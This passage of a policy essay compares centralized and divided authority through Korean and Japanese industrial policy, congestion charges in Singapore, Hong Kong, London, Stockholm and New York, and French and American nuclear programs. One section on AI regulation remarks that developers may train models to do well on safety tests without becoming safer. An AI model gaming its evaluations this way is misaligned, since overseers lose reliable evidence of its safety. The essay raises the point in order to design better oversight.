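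Production in the targeted group also became very concentrated. The largest tenth of its plants produced 65% of value added in 1968 and 93% in 1978, while the figure elsewhere stayed near 82%. Most of the misallocation was among plants that had opened during the drive. Kim and colleagues suspect favoritism toward the chaebol, Korea's family-run conglomerates, which also used profits from old businesses to support new ones. They couldn't test this directly because their data didn't include plant ownership. They also had no plant-level capital data for 1969 to 1977, so they could compare the start and end of the period but not track yearly changes.

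Korea's planners therefore seem to have chosen industries better than they chose firms. Japan's history was a good guide to which industries a country at Korea's stage could build, but officials in Seoul couldn't use it to judge which of two shipyards had the better managers. This is Hayek's knowledge problem on a smaller scale. Misallocation fell after the policy ended in 1979 but stayed above its pre-policy level.

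### Japan's support for declining industries

Japan's record is less impressive than the story of a ministry picking winners suggests. *Growth, Economies of Scale, and Targeting in Japan (1955-1990)* (Beason and Weinstein, 1993) found that a disproportionate share of government support went to slow-growing sectors, and found no evidence that the support had raised productivity.

The original analysis compared each sector's support with the average across sectors, since an advantage that every sector gets doesn't move workers or capital. Politically influential sectors received more support than average, as Pinkovskiy (2008) explains in *Growth, Productivity, and Policy Instruments During the Lost Decade*. Pinkovskiy repeated the analysis for the 1990s and again found no reliable link between support and productivity growth. Mining had by far the largest tax advantage, although its output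 was shrinking by about 3% a year.

These correlations could be misleading. If a government helps industries because they are in trouble, support will be correlated with slow growth even if it helps. Measuring subsidies and cheap loans also misses the ministry's informal guidance. Still, the results suggest that Japan's officials were not free to support whichever industries had the best prospects. Japan was a democracy, and its governing party needed the votes of farmers and other groups in decline, so even an established bureaucracy was hard to shield from politics.

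### Debt, favors and the crisis of 1997

Critics of the Korean model argue that the state disciplined business in the 1970s but was serving its interests by the 1990s. The conglomerates had grown by borrowing from banks that the government influenced, and many people assumed the government would never let the conglomerates fail. At the end of 1997, the thirty largest owed about five times as much as their shareholders had invested. That year several conglomerates collapsed, foreign banks stopped renewing their loans, and Korea had to ask the International Monetary Fund for a rescue.

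David Kang's *Crony Capitalism* (2002) argues that Korea had been corrupt all along. Politicians took enormous payments from conglomerates and gave them cheap loans in return. Corruption didn't ruin the country, because a few powerful politicians faced a few powerful firms. The state could destroy any one firm by cutting off its credit, but it needed the conglomerates for growth and political money. Kang calls the two sides mutual hostages, because neither could take too much from the other. The balance shifted toward business after Korea became a democracy in 1987 and politicians needed more money for elections.

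Kang's account makes Korea's success look more fragile than Evans's does. If good results came from a balance between two greedy groups, a country can't reproduce them just by hiring better civil servants. Kang's account also complicates the case against divided power, because Korea's government was more restrained when another group was strong enough to hurt it.

The collapse of the steelmaker Hanbo in January 1997 supports the critics. Haggard recounts in *Governance and Growth* that its managers had bribed politicians to influence bank lending. But he thinks industrial policy is a weak explanation for the crisis as a whole, because it had peaked in the late 1970s and governments had gradually dismantled it over the next two decades. The government also didn't rescue every company. It let Hanbo fail because the case was so embarrassing and the opposition exploited it so quickly.

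Defenders of the developmental state go further. Ha-Joon Chang argued in *Korea: the misunderstood crisis* (1998) that Korea got into trouble because it abandoned its old system in the 1990s, when the government stopped coordinating large investments and opened its financial markets without supervising them properly. Haggard's evidence partly supports this. Officials licensed many small merchant banks with little attention to whether they could manage risk, and these banks tended to borrow for short periods and lend for long ones.

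The two explanations are compatible. Korea's industrial drive created conglomerates so large that their failure would hurt the whole economy, and later governments removed the controls on them before building a regulator to replace those controls. Taiwan had also been a centralized developmental state, but its firms were smaller and less indebted, and it came through the 1997 crisis much better. So the Korean crisis probably had more to do with how Korea had financed its industries than with centralization.

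### Three governments in the same crisis

Haggard's comparison of Asian governments in 1997 gives more evidence about the effects of concentrating authority. Authority in Thailand was too divided, because prime ministers depended on coalitions of several weak parties, any of which could threaten to leave. The government put off dealing with failing finance companies until the cost was extraordinary.

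Indonesia had the opposite problem, because President Soeharto had almost complete control. The economy had mostly grown well for thirty years, and investors at first applauded his response to the crisis. Then he began protecting favored projects while punishing some of his friends' companies, and nobody could hold him to a consistent policy or say who would succeed him. He stayed in power for months while the damage grew. Indonesia suffered more than either Thailand or Korea, and its history closely fits the definition of brittleness.

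Korea's government also delayed, because the outgoing president had lost control of his party. But Kim Dae Jung won the election scheduled for December and started passing reforms before he took office. Thailand also replaced its government and changed its constitution. In both countries, democratic politics had contributed to the problem and then helped to correct it. Haggard also notes that Singapore and Hong Kong, neither of them democratic, managed the crisis well thanks to coherent governments and capable administrations.

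### The centralized states that failed

Studying only Japan, Korea and Taiwan gives a biased picture of strong central bureaucracies because all three succeeded. Haggard points out that the region's worst economic records also belong to autocracies, including North Korea, Cambodia and Myanmar. Ferdinand Marcos imposed authoritarian rule on the Philippines and looked to Korea and Taiwan as models, but he copied their concentration of power without their capacity or discipline. He and his allies took over profitable markets, manipulated the banks and stole outright, and the country had a serious financial crisis in 1984.

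In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested how much individual rulers affect economic growth. They studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, because the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. Park isn't among them because he was assassinated, and an assassination may be a response to how a country is doing. If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more after these deaths than at other times.

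Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed much more after a leader's death in autocracies than in democracies, where they found no clear effect. In autocracies, growth sometimes improved, as it did in China after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and sometimes got worse. Overall, Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which would make a country about a third richer after twenty years. The difference between autocracies and democracies is good evidence for Sah's prediction that results vary more when fewer people make the decisions.

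Autocracies don't seem to make up for their greater variation with better average growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It adjusted for each country's recent growth because countries often become democratic after an economic slump, which would make a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. It estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years. That is about 0.7 percentage points a year, far less than the gap between Korea and Zaire, and earlier studies that Haggard reviewed had mixed results.

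Neither study measured centralization itself, since democracies can also concentrate authority. Together they suggest that Korea's growth under Park was unusually good for his type of government.

### Could an AI regulator work this way?

In 1973, Korean officials wanted industries that already existed elsewhere, so they could visit a working steel mill in Japan before paying for one at home. Officials who regulate frontier AI can't look at a more advanced country to see which models turned out to be dangerous.

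An AI regulator also lacks a measure as good as exports. Korean officials knew something was wrong if a firm exported nothing, but an AI regulator could be wrong for years without a comparable sign. Governments that want to promote AI can use figures such as sales, and China's AI plans set targets for the size of the industry. Safety is harder to measure, since a year without a disaster proves little. Test scores help, but developers know a lot about the tests and may train models that do well on them without being safer.

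AI companies' interests also differ from those of the Korean firms. Korean companies wanted to grow, and the government paid them to do it. If Chibber is right, even Park could discipline firms only because they broadly agreed with his strategy. A safety regulator sometimes has to tell a company to give up revenue or let a competitor get ahead. The regulator can still punish disobedience, but it should expect more resistance and less honest information than Korea's planners got.

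It is risky for one ministry to both promote and regulate an industry. Japan's trade and industry ministry promoted nuclear power while a safety agency within it regulated the plants. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the previous year's Fukushima disaster had been man-made, and blamed collusion between the regulators and the industry. Japan then moved nuclear safety regulation to a separate body. A government that wants its AI companies to win a race could easily have the same conflict of interest.

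Mistakes in AI governance may also do more harm than Korea's mistakes in industrial policy did. Korea could merge half-empty factories after 1979 and still benefit from the good ones. The misallocation was expensive, but nobody outside Korea suffered much from it, and most of the harm built up slowly enough for a new government to reduce it.

The lessons Evans and Amsden emphasized transfer best to AI. An AI regulator needs staff who understand the companies' work well enough to learn from them and who don't depend on them for money or future jobs. It should also make approval conditional on results that neither it nor the company can easily manipulate. The nearest equivalent to Korea's foreign buyers would be outside testers who choose their own tests and are paid regardless of what they find. They could show that a model is dangerous but, unlike a buyer placing an order, couldn't show that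 it is good enough.

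## Did central control make congestion pricing work?

A congestion charge is a fee for driving on crowded roads at busy times. Most urban economists think some form of it is the best remedy for traffic jams, as Small and Gómez-Ibáñez (1998) reported in *Road Pricing for Congestion Management*. Cities have had workable technology since 1975, when Singapore ran its charge using paper stickers. Yet few cities charge, mainly because drivers object. Congestion pricing is therefore a good test of central control, since experts broadly agree on the policy and whether cities adopt it depends on politics.

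Economists argue that drivers should be charged for the delay they cause others. Suppose a driver joins a busy road and slows 1,000 other cars by one second each. The others lose about 17 minutes between them, but the driver has no reason to consider that time because they don't pay for it. A charge equal to the cost of the delay discourages only the trips that are worth less than that cost. Other remedies tend to lose their effect. New roads and better public transport can make driving cheaper and more pleasant, as Anas and Lindsey (2011) point out, and that attracts more drivers.

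Singapore, Hong Kong, London, Stockholm and New York all have capable administrations, but they differ in how many people could block a congestion charge. Comparing them therefore separates the effect of concentrated power from that of administrative capacity better than most comparisons do.

| City | Who could stop the charge | From commitment to charging | Early effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
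| Singapore | The cabinet | Announced May 1974, began June 1975 | 44% fewer vehicles entering in restricted hours |
| Hong Kong | The colonial governor and his council | Pilot approved 1983, scheme dropped | None (forecast: 20–24% fewer peak car trips) |
| London | The mayor | Mayor elected May 2000, charge began February 2003 | About 18% fewer vehicles entering |
| Stockholm | Parliament, the city council and, later, voters | Law passed 2004, trial began January 2006 | About 20% fewer vehicles crossing the boundary |
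| New York | State legislature, governor, federal government and courts | Law passed 2019, charge began January 2025 | About 11% fewer vehicles entering |

### Singapore starts fast and overshoots

In January 1974, Singapore's government set up a committee of officials from four ministries to deal with congestion. The committee announced its plan that May, and the scheme began on June 2, 1975. Anyone driving a car into the city center between 7:30 and 9:30 a.m. had to display a license costing S$3 a day, and officers at the entry points checked windshields by eye. Buses, trucks, motorcycles and cars carrying at least four people were exempt. According to Theseira's *Congestion Control in Singapore* (2020), the minister seems to have relied on general powers to regulate traffic, so parliament didn't need to pass a law for the scheme.

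Nobody had tried this before, so officials set the fee by judgment. They wanted to cut the number of private cars entering during those two hours by 25%, or about 7,000 of the 28,000 they thought entered. The number actually fell by 76.2%, from 32,421 to 7,727, about three times the intended percentage.

The overshoot looks smaller if all vehicles are counted. *Measuring the impacts of Singapore's area license scheme*, by the World Bank researchers Holland and Watson, describes the target as a 25–30% cut in all peak-hour traffic. Total traffic fell by 44% over a slightly longer period, less than car traffic did, because trucks and other exempt vehicles declined much less. By either measure, the charge was higher than it needed to be to meet the government's goal.

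Many of the missing cars had only moved to other times or roads. Some drivers arrived before 7:30, and others waited until 9:30. In the morning, people who worked on the far side of the city took the ring road, where Holland and Watson estimated that traffic slowed by 20%. In the evening, when there was no charge, they drove home through the center. Officials had expected the evening rush to shrink along with the morning one, but it fell by only 6%. They had also provided 10,000 parking spaces at the edge of the center, with shuttle buses, but hardly anyone used them.

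Economists disagreed about whether the scheme was worthwhile. Holland and Watson calculated a first-year return of at least 15% on the investment, counting only saved travel time. Bus riders from households without vehicles, by far the largest group of bus riders, saved about a minute per trip, while people who kept driving lost about a minute. Holland and Watson doubted that anyone would notice such changes. A commuter who leaves home half an hour early to avoid the fee may also spend no longer on the road but still lose half an hour of sleep. Wilson (1988), whose work Theseira cites, included the cost of traveling at a less convenient time and concluded that the scheme had made Singapore worse off overall.

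Wilson's result depends on how much people mind changing their schedules, which is hard to measure, and Holland and Watson left out benefits such as cleaner air and easier street crossings. But economists generally thought the charge was too high, because the streets inside the zone were underused while those around it were jammed.

The government fixed some problems quickly. It ended the exemption for taxis after three weeks and extended the morning hours after two months. But it took much longer to lower the price for cars. According to the National Library Board's *Area Licensing Scheme*, the daily fee rose to S$4 in January 1976 and S$5 in March 1980, and returned to S$3 only in 1989, when the government also began charging in the evening and ended most exemptions. *Urban Congestion Charging* (2007) notes one economist's later estimate that the right toll for 1990 traffic was about S$3.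 If the critics were right, the government took fourteen years to set a sensible price.

Theseira suspects that the government wanted free-flowing streets, whatever its stated target, in which case the high price was deliberate. It is hard to tell, because no independent regulator oversaw the charge and nobody outside the government could make it justify the figure. Singapore's officials were good at noticing drivers who gamed the rules, since a line of cars waiting for 9:30 is easy to see, but they could not see the trips that people gave up because the fee was too high.

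### Letting traffic speeds set the price

In 1998 Singapore replaced the paper licenses with an electronic system. Each car carries a device, and overhead gantries deduct a fee whenever the car passes under one. Drivers began paying for each entry instead of buying a day's unlimited access, and traffic in the center fell by another 10–15% even though the charges were lower.

The new system also changed how the government set prices. As more cars join a road, each one slows down, but at first more of them get through per hour. Beyond a certain point, both speed and flow fall. Singapore tries to keep traffic just short of that point, which means 45–65 kilometers an hour on expressways and 20–30 in the center. Officials review the charges every quarter. They raise the charge on an expressway if cars there average 40 kilometers an hour, and lower it if they average 70. When traffic collapsed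 during the Covid-19 pandemic, charges fell to zero for several months.

This rule seems to work well. Between 2005 and 2014 the number of private cars rose by about a third, from 401,638 to 536,882, while average peak speeds stayed inside the target bands. New and wider roads probably helped. Officials only need to watch the speeds and adjust the charge. They don't need to know what each trip is worth to its driver, which no central office could find out. Speeds give officials a measure of success that they can't easily dismiss, much as export orders did for Korea's planners.

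The rule can correct a price that misses the traffic target, but it can't show whether the target itself is right. Keeping roads near their maximum flow only approximates what economists recommend. Singapore's government has more experience with congestion pricing than any other, yet after 45 years of charging it had not published evidence that its prices were right. Theseira found no official estimate of whether the system makes Singaporeans better off, and few outside researchers have studied the question, partly because the government has rarely released detailed traffic data.

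### Bargaining with would-be car owners

Theseira thinks the common explanation for Singapore's success, a strong government and an obedient public, leaves out how much bargaining went on. Incomes were rising fast, many families wanted their first car, and leaders treated that wish as something they had to satisfy.

In 1989 parliament set up a committee on transport policy, which received 71 written submissions and heard from 28 groups. The committee warned that road charges were "just as painful if not more painful" than limits on car ownership, because drivers would feel them every day. But it also reasoned that if people paid to use the roads at busy times, the roads could support more cars, and more families could own one. In 1990 the government began auctioning a limited number of permits to own a car, and ministers later presented electronic charging as a way to issue more of them.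 They also restructured taxes on car ownership so that the new system wouldn't raise the total cost of driving.

Singapore's leaders could legally have imposed the charge without these concessions. They made them anyway, which suggests that even a government with few veto points may worry about angering the public. The bargain lasted until 2018, when the government stopped all growth in the number of cars. Theseira expects that leaders will now need a new argument for expanding the charges.

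Shopkeepers benefited less from congestion pricing, and their objections appear to have had some basis. When the government extended charging to the Orchard Road shopping district in 2005, retailers complained that it would keep customers away, and officials replied that it mostly deterred drivers who were passing through. A later study that Theseira cites found that after the charge rose by one dollar in two shopping areas in 2010, retail property prices there fell by 18.8% relative to other places.

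### The satellite system

Singapore is now replacing its gantries with satellite tracking, and this project has gone less smoothly. A government-linked company was already working on the technology in 2002. The government wanted to create new charging zones by changing software instead of building gantries, and it hoped the device in each car would also handle parking payments, navigation and other services. In 2016 it awarded a S$556 million contract.

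By then, most drivers had phones that did all of this. Theseira warned in 2020 that the new units, which have to last about ten years, risked becoming obsolete, and that dense city streets would still need roadside equipment because tall buildings disturb satellite signals. The transport authority began fitting the units in late 2023 and planned to finish in 2026. Many motorists complained about the design. The version for cars had three pieces, including a processor usually mounted near the front passenger's feet. The authority then let drivers do without the touchscreen.

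The authority had also said that the new system would not change how drivers are charged at first. It could eventually charge by distance, which the old gantries can't do, so the investment may still pay off. But Singapore spent two decades on a plan from before the smartphone, and it made only small changes when drivers objected. Its earlier electronic system wasn't especially quick either. Feasibility studies began in 1985 and charging in 1998, whereas the paper-sticker scheme took one year.

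### Hong Kong builds a system and gives it up

In the early 1980s, Hong Kong had, if anything, fewer formal checks on its executive than Singapore did. A governor appointed in London ran the colony with advice from a council, and no elected body could overrule him. His civil service was also very capable.

In 1982 Hong Kong's government tripled the annual license fee for private cars and doubled the tax on registering a new one. It wanted to hold growth in the number of cars to 5% a year. Like Singapore, it acted fast and overshot, and the number of licensed cars shrank by about a quarter, partly because of a recession.

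Officials disliked taxing people who rarely drove in busy areas, so in 1983 they approved a pilot of electronic road pricing. Engineers fitted electronic number plates to 2,600 vehicles and buried detectors at 18 sites. For six months a computer recorded the vehicles' movements and produced mock bills. The equipment worked very accurately. Consultants predicted that a full system would cut peak car trips by 20–24% and bring net benefits of US$95–119 million a year before the cost of collecting the charge.

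The government then consulted the district boards, new local bodies with elected members and only advisory powers. Nine boards voted against the scheme and ten wanted to postpone it. The governor's council postponed it in December 1985. In April 1987 a member of the Legislative Council asked what would happen to the leftover equipment (Hong Kong Legislative Council, 1987).

A government paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (1996) later attributed the decision to public concern about privacy. The monthly bills would have depended on a record of where and when each car had traveled. Britain had agreed in 1984 to hand Hong Kong over to China in 1997, so residents also couldn't be sure who would control such records. Small and Gómez-Ibáñez give three other reasons: the new board members wanted to show their independence, the recession had already reduced traffic, and many people didn't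 expect to benefit from the revenue. The government offered to lower its high license fees in return, but only late in the process.

Some of these problems had solutions. Singapore's 1998 system used prepaid cards, so it didn't need to keep a record of drivers who paid. But Hong Kong's pilot didn't include this technology, and a technical fix would not have removed people's suspicion that the charge was just another tax.

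After dropping the scheme, Hong Kong mostly avoided the severe and widespread congestion that the consultants had expected by the early 1990s unless license fees kept rising. A second study, which the Hong Kong Transport Department published in 2001, found that average urban speeds had stayed at about 20 kilometers an hour for two decades, thanks to ownership taxes, good public transport and new roads. It concluded that the city wouldn't need drastic new measures before 2006.

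Yet the same study estimated that road pricing would bring net benefits of HK$2 billion a year, ten times its annual running cost of HK$200 million. The two conclusions are consistent only because the study treated traffic as acceptable if it got no worse than before. Hong Kong was giving up a large gain every year by economists' standards, even though traffic wasn't much of a problem by its residents' standards.

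The study also concluded that road pricing was impossible without public consensus, and that consensus never formed. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Electronic road pricing schemes in selected places* (2022) describes how Hong Kong studied the idea three times between 1983 and 2009 without adopting it. In December 2023, forty years after approving the first pilot, the city began to vary the tolls at its three harbor tunnels by time of day.

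### One mayor decides in London

London shows that a democracy can also give one official the power to decide. A 1999 law created the office of mayor and let the mayor charge drivers. Ken Livingstone campaigned on a congestion charge and won the first mayoral election in 2000. The elected London Assembly could question him but couldn't block the scheme. Westminster's council sued to stop it and lost. On February 17, 2003, drivers began paying £5 a day to enter the center.

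According to Transport for London, the mayor's transport agency, about 18% fewer vehicles entered the charging zone in the first year, and delays fell by about 30%. Traffic remained lower, but by 2008 delays had returned to their old level. The agency blamed roadworks and its own decision to give more street space to buses and pedestrians. Critics concluded that the charge had stopped working. Delays might have been worse without the charge, but no one can observe what would have happened in that case.

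Public support rose from around 40% before the charge to more than half once people had tried it, and Livingstone won again in 2004. In *An idea whose time has (finally) come?*, Norris (2015), who was Livingstone's Conservative opponent in both elections and had no reason to flatter him, doubts that Londoners would have approved the charge if asked first. Two other British cities did ask first, and their voters rejected similar schemes by about three to one in Edinburgh in 2005 and nearly four to one in Manchester in 2008.

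Livingstone's power to act alone also passed to his successor. In 2007 Livingstone extended the zone westward despite strong local opposition. Boris Johnson defeated him the next year, consulted the public and abolished the extension by early 2011. The reversal came within four years, whereas Singapore's high prices lasted fourteen, and the obvious difference is that Londoners could replace their mayor.

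*Urban Congestion Charging* compares London with Singapore and concludes that both succeeded mainly because the charge was part of a wider package of transport policies. London, for example, added many more buses before charging began. This suggests that the government's capacity to deliver services mattered more than the concentration of power. A mayor can impose a charge single-handedly, but people give up driving more easily if the city can run a decent bus service.

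### Stockholm tries it and then votes

Stockholm's charge faced more obstacles. Sweden's constitution treats such a charge as a tax, so the national parliament had to approve it. The city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce one. But the national Social Democrats needed the Green Party's support to stay in power, and the Greens demanded a trial. Parliament passed the law in 2004, and a legal dispute over the equipment contract then delayed the start.

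The trial ran for seven months, from January 3 to July 31, 2006. Drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor each time they crossed the boundary of the inner city, depending on the time of day. Traffic across the boundary fell by about 20% almost at once. When the trial ended, most of the lost traffic came back, and when the charge returned in August 2007, traffic fell again. This is better evidence that the charge reduced traffic than we have from the other cities, because other causes, such as a recession or a new road, are unlikely to have come and gone on the same dates as the charge.

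Stockholm held a referendum in September 2006, after residents had lived with and without the charge, and just over half voted for it. Suburban towns that held their own votes, where many residents would have to pay the charge, mostly rejected it. On the same day, a center-right coalition whose parties had largely opposed the charge won the national election. The coalition kept the charge anyway and promised to spend the revenue on new roads, which made the suburbs and many drivers less hostile.

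Support for the charge rose from about a third of residents before the trial to about half at the time of the vote and around 70% by 2011, according to surveys that the Swedish transport economist Jonas Eliasson collected. People saw that traffic fell and that their own lives changed less than they had feared. Some may also just have got used to the charge.

Drivers had reason to resist the charge at first. In the textbook analysis, a congestion charge leaves drivers as a group worse off unless the government spends the revenue on them, because the fees they pay exceed the value of the time they save. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2012), in *Estimating welfare effects of congestion charges in real world settings*, got the same result when they applied a simple model to Stockholm, but they point out that the model omits three things: some people value time much more than others, shorter lines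 of cars stop blocking the junctions behind them, and drivers can travel at another time. Each of these can make a charge better for drivers than the textbook analysis suggests. Stockholm commuters could hardly have worked out these effects in advance, but they could learn something about them by driving to work in February 2006.

The timing of a vote therefore matters, because residents who vote before trying the charge may reject a policy they would come to like. This may have happened in Edinburgh and Manchester, although their schemes may also have been worse than those adopted elsewhere. Singapore and London avoided the problem by introducing charges without a referendum, and Stockholm avoided it by holding its referendum after a trial.

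### New York's many obstacles

New York took much longer than the others. Mayor Michael Bloomberg proposed a charge in 2007, and the city council approved it in 2008. But the city needed the state's permission, and the State Assembly's leaders declined to hold a vote.

The state changed its mind in 2019, when it needed money for the subway. Its legislature ordered the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, the state agency that runs the city's public transport, to charge drivers entering Manhattan below 60th Street. Charging could have begun in early 2021, but it needed federal approval because some of the streets had received federal money. The first Trump administration never decided what kind of environmental review it wanted, so the review began only after the Biden administration chose one, and it lasted until 2023. New Jersey, whose commuters would pay, sued, as did a teachers' union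 and local politicians on Staten Island. By early 2024 the authority was holding back construction contracts because it couldn't be sure of the revenue.

The last delay came from the governor, not from a court or a legislature. On June 5, 2024, less than four weeks before the planned start, Kathy Hochul paused the scheme indefinitely, saying that a $15 charge would hurt working people. Many observers thought she was worried about that year's elections. Supporters of the charge sued her, arguing that the law did not allow the pause. In November, after the elections, she revived the scheme with a $9 peak charge, and it began on January 5, 2025.

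In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), Cody Cook and co-authors used Google Maps data to measure how the charge affected traffic speeds. They used traffic in other American cities to estimate what speeds would have been without it. Speeds in the tolled zone rose by 11%. On a street where traffic had moved at 8 miles an hour, that is less than one extra mile an hour, but hundreds of thousands of people benefit every day. Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone that many drivers use to reach it. In Singapore in 1975, by contrast, a much harsher charge pushed cars onto the ring road and slowed traffic there.

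The effect on air quality is disputed. Researchers at Cornell University reported that peak levels of fine particles in the zone fell by 22% in the first six months, while other analyses found little change. The 22% fall seems too large for the charge alone to explain. About 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone, so even if traffic produced half of its particles, the expected drop would be only 5% or 6%. Cleaner vehicles and smoother driving could have lowered particle levels further, but the weather could have done so too.

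Opinion in New York shifted toward the charge, as it had in London and Stockholm. In a Siena College poll in December 2024, a clear majority of the city's voters opposed it. By March 2025, 42% wanted to keep it and 35% wanted to end it.

### Courts that delay and courts that protect

On February 19, 2025, six weeks after charging began, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy tried to end congestion pricing by withdrawing federal approval. The state agency sued the same day and kept charging drivers. Duffy later threatened to withhold money from New York if the charge continued. In May, federal judge Lewis Liman barred the federal government from punishing New York while the case went on, and in early March 2026 he ruled that the termination was unlawful.

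The same features of American government that delayed New York's congestion charge later protected it. The city needed state and federal approval, and opponents could sue, which helped to delay the charge for years. Later, the state's independence and the courts' power to restrain federal officials kept one of those officials from ending the charge with a letter. As Tsebelis's theory would predict, the many veto points protected the existing policy, which by 2025 was the charge.

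At the current charge, the agency raises roughly $500 million a year after costs, so starting four years late lost it something like $2 billion, or less if the pandemic would have kept drivers away. Drivers and bus passengers also lost four years of faster travel. But an abrupt end in 2025 would have cost New York that revenue every year from then on.

The protection would have worked just as well for a bad charge, but it only stopped the federal government from overriding New York. The state can still change or repeal its own law, so the people who live with the charge have a way to get rid of it.

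### How much the five cities can show

Central control probably helped Singapore start its first scheme quickly. Charging began about a year after the announcement, roughly a sixth of the time New York needed after passing its law. But Stockholm needed only about a year and a half between its law and its trial. Singapore was also faster partly because it used stickers, which are easier to introduce than thousands of cameras and electronic devices. The drawback of Singapore's speed was that the charge started too high and stayed that way for years.

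Hong Kong's attempt at congestion pricing failed even though the city had concentrated authority, skilled officials and working equipment. People didn't trust the government not to misuse the records or the money. Authority alone hasn't been enough in mainland China either. Beijing's government announced plans for a congestion charge in the 2010s but didn't carry them out, although the city had some of the world's worst traffic and the government faced no elected opposition.

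Stockholm's charge needed a coalition bargain, an act of parliament and a referendum. It had about the same effect on traffic as London's and eventually won wide public support. A city can therefore adopt a good charge without putting the decision in one person's hands. But Stockholm was lucky that a small party that cared about the issue held the balance of power.

Five cities are too few to estimate how much concentration of power matters in general. They are also the famous cases, and all five governments had plenty of capacity, so they can't show what a weak administration would do with as much freedom as Singapore's. The strongest pattern among them is that people in London, Stockholm and New York liked the charge better after it started, and could still vote out the politicians responsible. This pattern has little to do with how many people could block the charge.

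A government can tell from traffic counts within weeks whether a charge is too high, and can lower it the next morning. Even so, until 1989 Singapore kept a price that most economists thought too high. An AI regulator has no measure as quick or as clear, so it could take even longer to relax a rule that is too strict.

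## Do centralized systems roll out new technology faster and more safely?

Mistakes in building a power station, which may run for sixty years, are much harder to undo than a badly set road toll, which a city can change overnight. When mistakes are hard to undo, good supervision matters as much as speed, and a government can do well at one and badly at the other. Nuclear power, COVID-19 tests and driverless taxis each allow a comparison between the United States and a more centralized government.

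### One reactor design, built again and again

France was generating much of its electricity from imported oil in 1973, when oil prices roughly quadrupled within a few months. In March 1974 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large nuclear reactor program without a vote in parliament. The state-owned utility EDF ordered all the reactors, and a single company, Framatome, supplied them, at first under license from the American firm Westinghouse. EDF connected 58 of these reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999, including a few it had started before the announcement. They came in three sizes, and reactors of the same size were very similar.

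The United States built more reactors in total, but nobody planned them as a group. Dozens of utilities ordered from four main suppliers, and their engineers adapted the design to each site. A utility needed one federal license to build a plant and another to run it, and opponents could contest both in hearings and then in court. After a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, federal regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction. Utilities eventually canceled almost half of the about 250 reactors they had ordered.

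| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered reactors | One state-owned utility | Dozens of utilities |
| Typical build time | About 6 years at first, 9–13 for the last four | About 6 years at first, about 12 by the mid-1980s |
| Construction cost per kilowatt, after inflation | Roughly doubled from the first plant to the most expensive | Nearly tripled for reactors finished after Three Mile Island |
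| Nuclear share of electricity in 1974 | 8% | 6% |
| Nuclear share of electricity in 1990 | 75% | 19% |

The American cost figure comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. The French figure comes from the national audit court, which published EDF's actual spending in 2012. In 2010 prices, a kilowatt of capacity cost €1,070 at the first plant, Fessenheim, and €2,060 at Chooz, where EDF introduced a new design. The cost then fell to €1,370 at Civaux, which repeated the Chooz design. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015) also found, in French and American data, that costs fell when the same engineering firm built the same model again. France's advantage therefore came partly from repetition, which a large private company could also achieve.

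American veto points were especially expensive because opponents could use them late in a project. A Long Island utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never sold power commercially. In 1983, when the plant was nearly finished, the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the state's governor backed the county. If the county had been able to refuse ten years earlier, residents would have had the same protection at a small fraction of the cost.

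Much else differed between the two countries. France had little coal or gas of its own, while American utilities could burn cheap domestic coal. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected in both countries after 1973, and American utilities also faced very high interest rates around 1980, so canceling a reactor was often sensible. EDF kept building and ended up with more capacity than France needed, so it ran some reactors below full power and exported the surplus. The French program looks better now than it did in 1990, partly because people care more about carbon emissions, though France did not build the reactors to reduce them.

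France's later record suggests that central authority wasn't enough to build quickly once the country had lost building capacity. EDF began another reactor, Flamanville 3, in 2007 and expected to finish it in 2012 for €3.3 billion. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, after spending about four times as much. France still had one dominant state-controlled utility, but it had built almost no reactors in the years before Flamanville 3, and many experienced welders and engineers had retired. The new design was also more complicated. The United States had lost capacity too, and two reactors begun in 2013 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had similar troubles and cost over $30 billion.

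It is harder to say which country supervised its reactors better, because their records are too similar to show that either system was safer. In the 1970s France's nuclear safety office was a small part of the industry ministry, which was promoting the nuclear program, and parliament made the safety authority fully independent only in 2006. The United States separated regulation from promotion in 1975, but it had the worse accident, at Three Mile Island. Neither country has had a reactor accident that clearly killed members of the public.

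### Common-mode failure

The main risk of France's approach became visible in late 2021. During a routine inspection at Civaux, EDF found cracks in pipes that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. The cause was stress corrosion, in which metal under strain slowly cracks. EDF shut down other reactors with similar pipes and found more cracks. At the worst point in 2022, it had twelve reactors shut down for confirmed or suspected corrosion and many others for maintenance that the pandemic had delayed. France's nuclear output fell from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, a drop about as large as Belgium's yearly electricity use. During a European energy crisis, France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over forty years.

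This was a common-mode failure, like the identical computers that shut down together on the Ariane 5 rocket. A shared design is risky even if it is no worse than any other. Suppose a country has 50 reactors, each with a 2% chance per year of closing because of a design flaw. An average of one reactor will close each year whether or not they share a design, but far more could close in the worst years if they do.

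| Designs in use | Chance of losing at least ten reactors in a year | Chance of losing all 50 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 different designs | 1 in 20 million | Practically zero |
| Five designs, ten reactors each | About 1 in 10 | 1 in 300 million |
| One design | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |

The table assumes that a flaw closes every reactor with the same design, and that different designs fail independently. With five designs, the country often loses ten reactors but almost never loses all 50. It usually loses none if it has only one design, so its planners may look very competent for decades. The better choice depends on how many reactors the country can do without. If it can import enough power to replace ten reactors but not 50, it should use several designs, even if each costs more to build.

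France was somewhere between the extremes. The 32 oldest reactors still running, which had stayed close to Westinghouse's design, showed little of this corrosion. The cracks were mostly in later models, whose pipe layout French engineers had changed. Without these differences between models, the year would have been much worse.

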